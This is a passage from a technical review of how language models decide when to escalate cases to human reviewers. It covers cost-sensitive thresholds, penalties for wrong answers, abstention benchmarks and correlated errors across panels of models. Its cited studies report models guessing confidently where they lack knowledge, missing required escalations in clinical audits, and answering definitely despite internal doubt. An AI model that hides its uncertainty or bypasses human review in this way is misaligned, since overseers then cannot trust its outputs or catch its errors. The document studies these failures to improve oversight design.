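*Act or Escalate?* assigns the same cost to every wrong action. Approving a loan that the lender refused counts as much as refusing one that the lender approved, and passing a toxic comment counts as much as removing a harmless one. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which trains a second model to decide when a content-moderation model should escalate, also uses a single error cost. Equal costs lead to one confidence threshold for both answers. With the costs used earlier for the messaging platform, a system with a perfect reviewer needs 99% confidence to clear a message but only 80% to flag one. The experiments above can't show whether a language model would use different thresholds for the two answers when their error costs differ.

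Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested unequal costs directly in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, but did not give the models an option to escalate. They gave four models the medical records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. The models were Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. The prompts used three wordings to state that a miss was up to 20 times as costly as a false alarm, or the reverse.

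Raising the cost of a miss should make "high" more likely, and raising the cost of a false alarm should make it less likely. When the stated cost rose from 2 to 20, only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording shifted correctly for both errors. These were the two larger models with the original wording, and neither shifted correctly for both errors when the researchers rephrased the sentence. In eight of the other ten combinations, a larger number shifted the answer mostly the same way whichever error it referred to.

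Liu and colleagues could recover each patient's risk from the models' internal activations about as well as conventional classifiers predict it. They could also recover which error the prompt had described as worse, but the models seldom combined the two pieces of information correctly in their answers. When the prompt stated no costs, all four models tended to answer "high", catching 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes but also flagging 51% to 72% of those who did not.

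For *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 fictional healthcare episodes in which a model could answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. Some episodes lacked a crucial fact, contained contradictory information or revealed a warning sign only after the request. A correct decision on whether to escalate earned 1 point, an unnecessary escalation lost 1 and a missed one lost 5.

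They tested five open-weight models, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters, on 320 of the episodes, 100 of which required escalation. Even with a checklist of risks and a warning that missed escalations were the more harmful error, the models missed between 32% (Qwen3.5-9B) and 97% (Qwen3-1.7B) of the required escalations. Qwen3-1.7B scored −0.82 points per episode and Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.69, both worse than the −0.375 that a program would have scored by escalating everything. For Gemma-3-4B, the checklist and warning raised the share of missed escalations from 36% to 48%.

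Accuracy on straightforward episodes did not reliably predict these failures. Qwen3.5-9B chose an acceptable action in 97% of the episodes with complete and consistent information, but missed almost a third of the required escalations overall. Some models responded to the danger but chose too weak an action. When escalation was required, Llama-3.2-3B asked for clarification 70% of the time and escalated only 10%. The warning sign often appeared in the models' written reasons.

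Zheng and colleagues reduced missed escalations to between 12% and 24% by adding a program that searched the text for contradictions, missing information and dangerous symptoms and could override the model. Specificity, the share of episodes not needing escalation that the system did not escalate, was 83% to 93%. However, the program relied on particular phrases, and when the researchers reworded them, each of its three detectors went from recognising all of them to recognising none. The benchmark is also limited because one author set the correct actions and no clinician checked them.

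Neither study let a model choose between clearing, flagging and review with a separate cost for each outcome, so neither tested whether a language model can apply the two thresholds in the cost formulas. But their results give little reason to expect the small open-weight models they tested to do so reliably.

### Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers

In question answering, a model can similarly either answer or say "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers the score. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

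*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target *t* in the prompt and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. This is the same choice as in *Act or Escalate?* at a cost ratio of 4, because an abstention scores one point less than a correct answer and a wrong answer scores four points less.

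A follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more when the target was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, the score they would have received for never answering. Having each model compare two of its own answers and abstain if they disagreed improved the scores. With a penalty of 1, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

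A model that abstains often isn't necessarily following the target it was given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models, saved at different stages of training. At a target of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase in the target lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, although a higher target should raise it.

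An abstention rate of 91% leaves little room for an increase, but Moon also tested four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the target much more strongly when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was right. As with the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, applying a threshold to a given probability did not carry over to questions where the model had to judge the probability itself.

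Moon's attempt at fine-tuning also shows that a learned rule can be fragile. A version of OLMo 3 7B trained on targets of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at the 50% target. It should have answered more at 30%, a more lenient target not used in training, but it answered only 17%. At a 75% target, adding an instruction to reply in a few words raised the share it answered from 1% to at least 93%.

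Alternatively, a program can apply the threshold instead of the model. In Moon's version, the model answers every question and then judges whether its answer is correct. The program calibrates that judgement against labelled questions and withholds the answer if the result is below the target. With a target of 50%, this method scored higher than the "I abstain" line for all 12 models. But when Moon calibrated it on one trivia dataset and applied it to another with a target of 75%, it scored worse than never answering.

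### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Some questions have no definite answer, however much a model knows. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, outdated facts or missing details. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is in milligrams per kilogram and the dog's weight isn't given. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

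To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and the decline extended to mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention and sometimes worsened it.

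The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models have some internal recognition that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. The fault may therefore lie partly in how training rewards the final answer, as AbstentionBench suggests. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

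*Act or Escalate?* is partly consistent with this result. Reasoning improved decisions in that paper, but it made Qwen3.5-9B escalate less unless the prompt also gave costs. GPT-5-mini made better choices with more reasoning even without costs, so the effect probably depends on the model and its training. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, and results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

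### How often current models guess

The most recent evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on subjects including business, launched by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025). Its score penalises wrong answers. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one to a difficult question. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. This resembles a false-negative rate for abstention, because it measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining.

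Rates vary greatly between models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The lowest rate in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. This version dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with older ones.

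A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest guessing rate, at 8%, so a low rate does not mean that a model knows much. A model with a high overall score may also guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, and answers 79% of questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it answers about 12% of questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

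Such guessing can still raise the score under this scoring system, because a wrong answer loses only as much as a correct one gains, so answering is worthwhile at any confidence above 50%. If each wrong answer lost three points, Fable's errors would subtract 36 points instead of 12, and a model that knew less but guessed less could overtake it. An operator whose errors have serious consequences should therefore not choose a model by its net score.

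Artificial Analysis tests factual recall, not whether a model hands a dangerous case to a person, and none of the escalation experiments above included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. The clinical audits by Chatrath and colleagues covered models newer than GPT-5-mini, but a separate policy decided which answers to escalate. The thresholds measured for GPT-5-mini and the other older models are unlikely to predict their successors' thresholds reliably. Because the guessing rate can fall from 92% to 51% between one model and the next, operators have good reason to measure escalation again on their own cases whenever they change models.

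## Measurements of shared error: why models can agree and be wrong

An operator who doesn't trust one model to know when to escalate can run several and involve a person only when the models disagree. The reasoning behind this rule goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. He assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. He proved that the majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority of nine 99.9%.

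Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters can err together without influencing each other, because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. For example, a witness who lies convincingly misleads every juror.

Misleading cases also limit how accurate a larger group can be. Suppose each voter is right on 95% of ordinary cases but only 20% of misleading ones, and a tenth of all cases are misleading. A single voter is then right 87.5% of the time, and a majority of five is right 90.5% of the time. Adding more voters lowers accuracy towards 90%, because the majority in a larger group is almost certain to get the misleading cases wrong.

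### Two detectors that miss the same threats

Suppose two detectors screen messages for threats and each misses 10% of them. The share that both miss depends on the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are independent, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the detectors always miss the same threats. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the joint rate as the sum of two terms:

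*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With independent misses, both detectors miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1% of threats. With a correlation of 0.4, both miss 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 threats.

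| | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors catch the threat | 8,100 | 8,460 |
| Only one catches it | 1,800 | 1,080 |
| Both miss it | 100 | 460 |

If the operator escalates only when the detectors disagree, the reviewer sees the threats in the second row and none of those in the third. Correlation raises the number of joint misses from 100 to 460. It also shortens the review queue, because the detectors disagree less often, and an operator who tracked only the disagreement rate might mistake the shorter queue for an improvement.

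The false omission rate would barely show the problem either, because it stays low whenever threats are rare. If these are the only threats among a million messages, and both detectors clear the same 900,000 harmless ones, correlation raises the rate only from 0.01% to 0.05%.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes puts a figure on this loss. For *k* voters whose errors have an average pairwise correlation φ, it is

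*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. A correlation of φ between votes multiplies the variance of the average of *k* votes by 1 + (*k* − 1)φ, so the panel is worth only *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/φ, so at a correlation of 0.4 a panel of any size is worth less than 2.5 independent votes.

Kohli (2026) measured shared error in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

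The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same error rates. Panels of five were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average, so going from five judges to nine added only 0.22.

The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other 681 items. However, sending every split verdict to a reviewer would have meant reviewing 68% of the items, and would still have left 29 of the panel's 280 errors unreviewed.

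The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers changed. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and three other datasets gave values from 1.99 to 2.48. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the datasets with human labels, but that comparison favours people because their own majority defines the correct answer.

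The effective number of votes depends only on correlations between pairs of detectors, which do not determine how often a whole panel fails together. If the earlier example included a third detector, also with a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, the same pairwise figures could mean that all three miss the same 460 threats or that there is no threat all three miss.

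Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and measures the difference on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote or other way of choosing among their answers could have solved those problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even 3.0% is above the prediction.

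### Different models, same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

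On the second leaderboard, a shared developer or base architecture was associated with a match rate about 7 percentage points higher. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. The models in this study are now at least 18 months old, but if the pattern still holds, an operator who upgrades every model on a panel may gain accuracy while making the models' errors less independent.

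Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each developer to grade the others. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. An operator who audits one model with another will undercount misses for the same reason.

Newer models also make the same mistakes as one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fifteen models with the same average accuracy, 74.6%, but independent errors would have reached about 98% by majority vote.

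At least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but the votes alone don't show which model to believe. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority did worse than Gemini partly because of this correlation and partly because the two weakest models, which were right less than 59% of the time, had votes that counted as much as Gemini's.

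Choosing models from different developers would have done little to avoid shared errors in Kohli's panel, because the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.603. Gorbett and colleagues tested the same strategy on 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters by measuring how often two models accepted the same false claim. They obtained the models' verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

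Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). A second probe disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes. Contradictions reveal some of the rest, since two models sometimes both accept a claim and its opposite.

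Family matters so little because correlation accounts for only about half of the shared error in these data. The rest comes from the first term of the formula, which depends only on the error rates. Using probes instead of the models' text answers reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of this reduction came from better accuracy, since the first term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the second term, which reflects correlation, fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. In the example of the two detectors, reducing each miss rate from 10% to 8% would prevent about as many joint misses as reducing the correlation from 0.4 to 0.3.

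### One model agreeing with itself

The cheapest panel is a single model that answers the same question many times. Its answers differ because it chooses words partly at random. Taking the majority answer removes much of that randomness but does not correct errors the model makes consistently.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random variation from bias in a task that asks models for rough numerical estimates. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, the deviations from its average answer were almost uncorrelated, at −0.01 to 0.03. The average errors of different models correlated at about 0.65. A panel of different models can therefore cancel only the part of each model's bias that the others do not share.

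Agreement among one model's repeated answers is nevertheless a common measure of confidence. Ding (2026) tested this measure in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 answers from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three people on a graduate course had collected the answers, asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

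A model's majority answer was right more often when more of its answers agreed, but the relationship was weak, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. It was weakest for the largest model, GPT-4.1, on GPQA. In 77% of those runs, at least 80% of the model's answers to a question agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement runs, compared with 52% of all runs.

On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, even though participants wrote their own prompts. Taking more samples would only have made these wrong answers look more certain.

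GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the main study included no models trained to reason at length. Ding also ran a small check on newer Claude models, using ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent but slightly more accurate, with 63% of its answers correct compared with 58% for Opus.

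*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares the two kinds of agreement directly and finds that errors correlate most strongly between repeated answers from one model. The table applies the formula above to correlations from three of these papers to show what nine votes would be worth. The tasks and models differ, so only the first three rows are directly comparable.

| Source of the votes | Average correlation | Value of nine votes |
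|---|---|---|
| One model, repeated answers (*LLMs as a Jury*) | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Models from one family (*LLMs as a Jury*) | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| Models from different families (*LLMs as a Jury*) | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 15 models, mixed questions (Chen) | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| Nine judges, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |

### Where shared errors come from

If every model gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, their errors will be correlated even if nothing else connects the models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for differences in question difficulty. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

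However, they estimate difficulty from the models' own results, so a question counts as hard if many models miss it. A blind spot that all the models share then looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them seemed to vanish, and it reappeared as they added models from other developers. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

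Kohli avoids this circularity by measuring each item's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed about it. This measure explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Questions that people find hard therefore explain only part of the shared error, though the same items may be hard for language models in particular.

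Some shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, because a wrong key marks the same correct answers as wrong for every good model. Studies that checked for this found that it explained a small part of the total. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* marked 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error by only 5.3%.

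Bad or ambiguous questions are more common among those that nearly every model misses. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten hardest Colombian questions and judged one flawed, one ambiguous and one a matter of contested doctrine. The flawed question had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Two others depended on a document missing from the prompt.

Missing information of this kind affects every member of a panel, so adding models will not help. Forecasting is an extreme example, because the deciding information does not yet exist. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But part of that correlation would exist even among forecasters with nothing in common, because an event nobody could have foreseen gives them all similar errors.

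Attractive wrong options also cause shared errors. If one wrong option is a popular misconception, two otherwise unrelated models will often both choose it. Kim and colleagues used a random baseline that treats all wrong options as equally tempting. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for differences in appeal by estimating from other models how often wrong answers to the same questions coincide, then compared 38 models on ten benchmarks.

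Tieman and Markou found that models shared fewer wrong answers when they structured their text more differently on unrelated prompts, even after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was modest, at −0.22, but it suggests that tempting options don't fully explain shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) shows that models can all get a question wrong without choosing the same wrong answer. All 37 models in the study failed on 160 of about 12,000 questions. On some of these they all chose the same wrong option, while on others they agreed no more than random guessing would predict.

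The layout of a test can also make models agree. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, although the size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions. Ali (2026) studied 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* and found that a preference for certain answer letters was the largest shared pattern after overall skill, but this result depended on one small model. Models can also fail together when there are no options to choose from. When Chen asked GPQA questions in free-response form, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them.

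Researchers often attribute shared errors to common training data, which is the hardest explanation to test. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests it alongside similar feedback training and architectures, but tests none of the three. Tieman and Markou likewise offer convergence in training data and methods only as an intuition. Isolating the effect of data would require training language models that differ only in their data, which none of these studies did.

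The closest test, *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021), collected 82 image classifiers and compared those with similar accuracy. Errors overlapped most between copies of one model trained from different random starting points. They overlapped less when the models had different settings, architectures or training objectives, and least when they were trained on different datasets. A standard model with 76.5% accuracy and a model trained on other data, with 75.5% accuracy, reached 83.4% when combined. However, the models with the least overlap tended to differ in both data and training objective, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

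An operator can set an escalation rule without settling these questions. A threat that both detectors miss goes unreviewed whatever the cause, so the operator needs to know what share of real threats both miss. Benchmarks cannot supply that figure, because most of their questions do not involve searching for rare positives. As with a single model, the review queue cannot either, because it leaves out the messages that were cleared. The operator therefore has to label a random sample of the messages that both detectors cleared. In the million-message example, this would turn up about one missed threat for every 2,000 messages read.

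## Tests of escalation rules based on agreement

An operator who runs several models on each case has to decide what each pattern of votes should lead to. There are four main rules:

- *Escalate on any disagreement.* The system acts on unanimous votes and sends split votes to a reviewer. It lets through every error that all the models share, whether a miss or a false alarm.
- *Flag if any model flags.* A single vote is enough to treat the case as positive. This reduces misses and increases false alarms.
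- *Clear only if all clear.* The system clears a case when no model objects and sends everything else to a reviewer, who can catch the false alarms.
- *Accept the most-agreed share.* The operator ranks cases by the share of votes for the leading answer, lets the system decide those at the top and sends the rest to reviewers.

The table applies the first three rules to the earlier example, in which two detectors each miss 10% of 10,000 threats and their misses have a correlation of 0.4. Both detectors clear 900,000 harmless messages. Suppose both flag another 20,000 harmless messages and only one flags the remaining 70,000. The last row adds a lenient rule for comparison. The counts are for a perfect reviewer. Costs are in thousands of reviews, with a miss costing as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as 5. The fallible reviewer again catches 90% of threats and correctly dismisses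 95% of harmless messages.

| Rule | Threats missed | Harmless messages flagged | Reviews | Cost, perfect reviewer | Cost, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate on disagreement | 460 | 20,000 | 71,080 | 217 | 245 |
| Flag if either flags | 460 | 90,000 | 0 | 496 | 496 |
| Clear only if both clear | 460 | 0 | 99,540 | 146 | 263 |
| Flag only if both flag, clear the rest | 1,540 | 20,000 | 0 | 254 | 254 |

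The first three rules all miss the 460 threats that both detectors clear. With a perfect reviewer, the lowest-cost rule clears only the messages that both detectors clear and sends her the rest, because she removes the false alarms without adding misses. With the fallible reviewer, flagging the messages that both detectors flag costs less than sending them to her, because she would miss a tenth of the threats among them.

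Flagging on a single vote works well when misses are very costly. Without a reviewer, it is better than the lenient rule once a miss costs more than about 65 false alarms. It is better than sending split votes to the fallible reviewer once a miss costs more than about 2,400 reviews.

Accepting the share of cases with the most agreement requires at least three votes per case and suits tasks where errors have similar costs. If eight of nine models clear a message and one flags it, the message ranks near the top with 89% agreement, even though that flag may be the only sign of a threat.

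The studies below test the first and last rules, mostly on questions with several possible answers. None tests the two asymmetric rules on rare positive cases.

### When consensus works

The best evidence for using agreement comes from mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* tested a panel of four models, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, which each solved every problem independently. In one experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the panel's answers determined which one to select. This selected a correct solution for 56.7% of the 30 AIME 2024 competition problems, the highest score possible with those solutions. Taking Qwen's own most common answer scored 36.7%, and having a single model grade the solutions scored 30.0%. The panel also matched or beat four models trained specifically to grade solutions.

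In another experiment, the panel answered directly. The table shows what happened when the system accepted only unanimous answers.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on all questions | Share answered unanimously | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% |
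| GPQA (science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

Unanimity raised accuracy on every benchmark, often by a lot, so it is worth using. But the two perfect scores cover only 16 problems and are consistent with a true error rate of up to 17%.

On GPQA, the whole panel agreed on 26 of 198 questions, and six of those 26 answers (23%) were marked wrong. Two of the six were grading mistakes, which leaves four errors, or 15%. In one of the genuine errors, all four models gave an energy per mole instead of per gram. The paper reports the six as a share of all 198 questions, or 3.0%, which can make the problem look small.

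*LLMs as a Jury* explains these results with a model that has two parts:

1. Each question has its own difficulty, which sets the probability that any model gets it right. Across questions, this probability follows a beta distribution with mean *a*, the models' average accuracy, and a spread that gives their errors a correlation of ρ.
2. A model that gets the question wrong gives one popular wrong answer with probability *s*. Otherwise it gives a wrong answer that no other model gives.

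The probability that all *M* models give the same wrong answer is then

*s*^*M* × the product of ((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*) for *j* from 0 to *M* − 1

where *k* = 1/ρ − 1. The product is the probability that every model is wrong, and *s*^*M* is the probability that they all choose the popular wrong answer.

For the two detectors, *a* is 0.9, ρ is 0.4 and *k* is 1.5. A detector that misses a threat can only output "harmless", so *s* is 1. The formula gives 0.10 × 0.46, or 4.6%, which is the joint miss rate in the example. For nine such detectors, it gives a joint miss rate of 0.7%, compared with one in a billion if their misses were independent.

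On an open-ended problem, *s* can be much lower. If it were 0.5, four models that were all wrong would give the same wrong answer only one time in sixteen. Consensus is strong evidence of a correct answer in mathematics partly because models can be wrong in many different ways, while a decision to clear or flag has only one wrong answer. High accuracy for unanimous answers on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that unanimous clearances would be safe.

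A version of the model with several popular wrong answers predicted the rate of shared wrong answers with an average error of 0.9 percentage points, which is large when the rates are small. On OlympiadBench, it predicted 2.2% and the actual rate was 4.0%. Chen's 67 models also failed together more often than a model based on pairwise correlations predicted, so an operator should directly measure how often models fail together.

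How well consensus works also depends on the choice of models. According to the paper, voting does not beat the best model when the models differ greatly in strength. On AIME 2024, a panel of different models was 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate than the same number of answers from one model of similar accuracy. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the gain was close to zero.

Agreement can be a worse signal for escalation even when the answers are more accurate. One measure of the signal is its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On AIME 2024, agreement within a panel of different models had an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower than agreement among one model's repeated answers, even though the panel was right more often.

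### Calibrating agreement against human judgements

An operator can treat agreement as a score, rather than requiring unanimity, and use labelled cases to decide how high the score must be to avoid escalation. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, did this for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. They showed a model five examples of one person's preferences, asked for its verdict, and repeated this with examples from four other people. The score is the average probability the model gave the leading verdict across the five runs, so it is high only when the five simulated people agree.

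"Trust or Escalate" used 500 human-labelled comparisons and fixed-sequence testing to set a score threshold for each model. Each case went first to Mistral-7B. If Mistral-7B's score was below its threshold, the case went to GPT-3.5, and if that score was also too low, to GPT-4. The system abstained if GPT-4's score was below its threshold too.

In a test on text summaries, the target was for 90% of accepted verdicts to match the majority of human annotators. The system decided 55.7% of comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, close to the intended 90%. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 90% met the target in only 42.0% of splits. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target in the calibration sample succeeded in 47.5% of splits, much like the simple rule that Tong and colleagues tested.

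The cases the system declined were also harder for people. On real chatbot conversations, human annotators agreed with one another 81.5% of the time on declined cases and 90.2% on accepted ones.

However, most of the improvement from Simulated Annotators came from asking GPT-4 several times with different examples, rather than from simulating people's preferences. On a set of chatbot answers, the method cut GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. When Jung and colleagues replaced the people's preferences in the examples with random labels, the error still fell to 0.113.

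The guarantee covers agreement with human preferences, which can be wrong about facts, and it counts all disagreements equally. It does not limit how many threats a system would miss.

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that human agreement with GPT-4 did not always rise with this score. They trained a small network to rank the cases instead, and its ranking met the target agreement more often. They say the guarantee depends on a steady relationship between score and risk. Fixed-sequence testing is valid without that relationship because it stops at the first threshold that fails. However, a few errors among the highest-scoring cases can stop it before it has accepted many cases.

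### Unanimous wrong answers in medicine

A threshold on agreement can't separate cases that all have full agreement. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied this problem in *Unanimously Wrong* with Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered each medical exam question eight times. If the answers differed, the system retrieved medical documents and the model tried again, for up to eight rounds.

On MedQA, 59% of questions had a unanimous answer in the first round, and 100 of those 746 answers (13.4%) were wrong. The error rate for unanimous first-round answers was 17.7% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro and 22.3% on MedMCQA. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, 29% of questions had a unanimous first-round answer, and 79.0% of those answers were wrong.

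Agreement reached in later rounds was less reliable. On MedQA, 58.2% of the answers that became unanimous only in the fourth round were wrong. The prompt for later rounds told the model to answer "towards lower entropy", in effect an instruction to converge. An operator who records only the final vote would treat these answers the same as those that were unanimous from the start.

Wang and colleagues proposed two checks for answers that were unanimous in the first round. The first tests whether the eight explanations support one another, based on the idea that explanations grounded in real knowledge should cite the same mechanism. A program extracts the concluding claim from each explanation, and a language model trained to recognise implication then estimates how strongly each claim implies each of the others. The program keeps the lower of the two estimates for each pair and averages these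 values over all 28 pairs. On MedQA, this score had an AUROC of only 0.587.

The second check looks for evidence against the answer:

1. The model writes search queries that could support another option.
2. The system retrieves up to eight documents.
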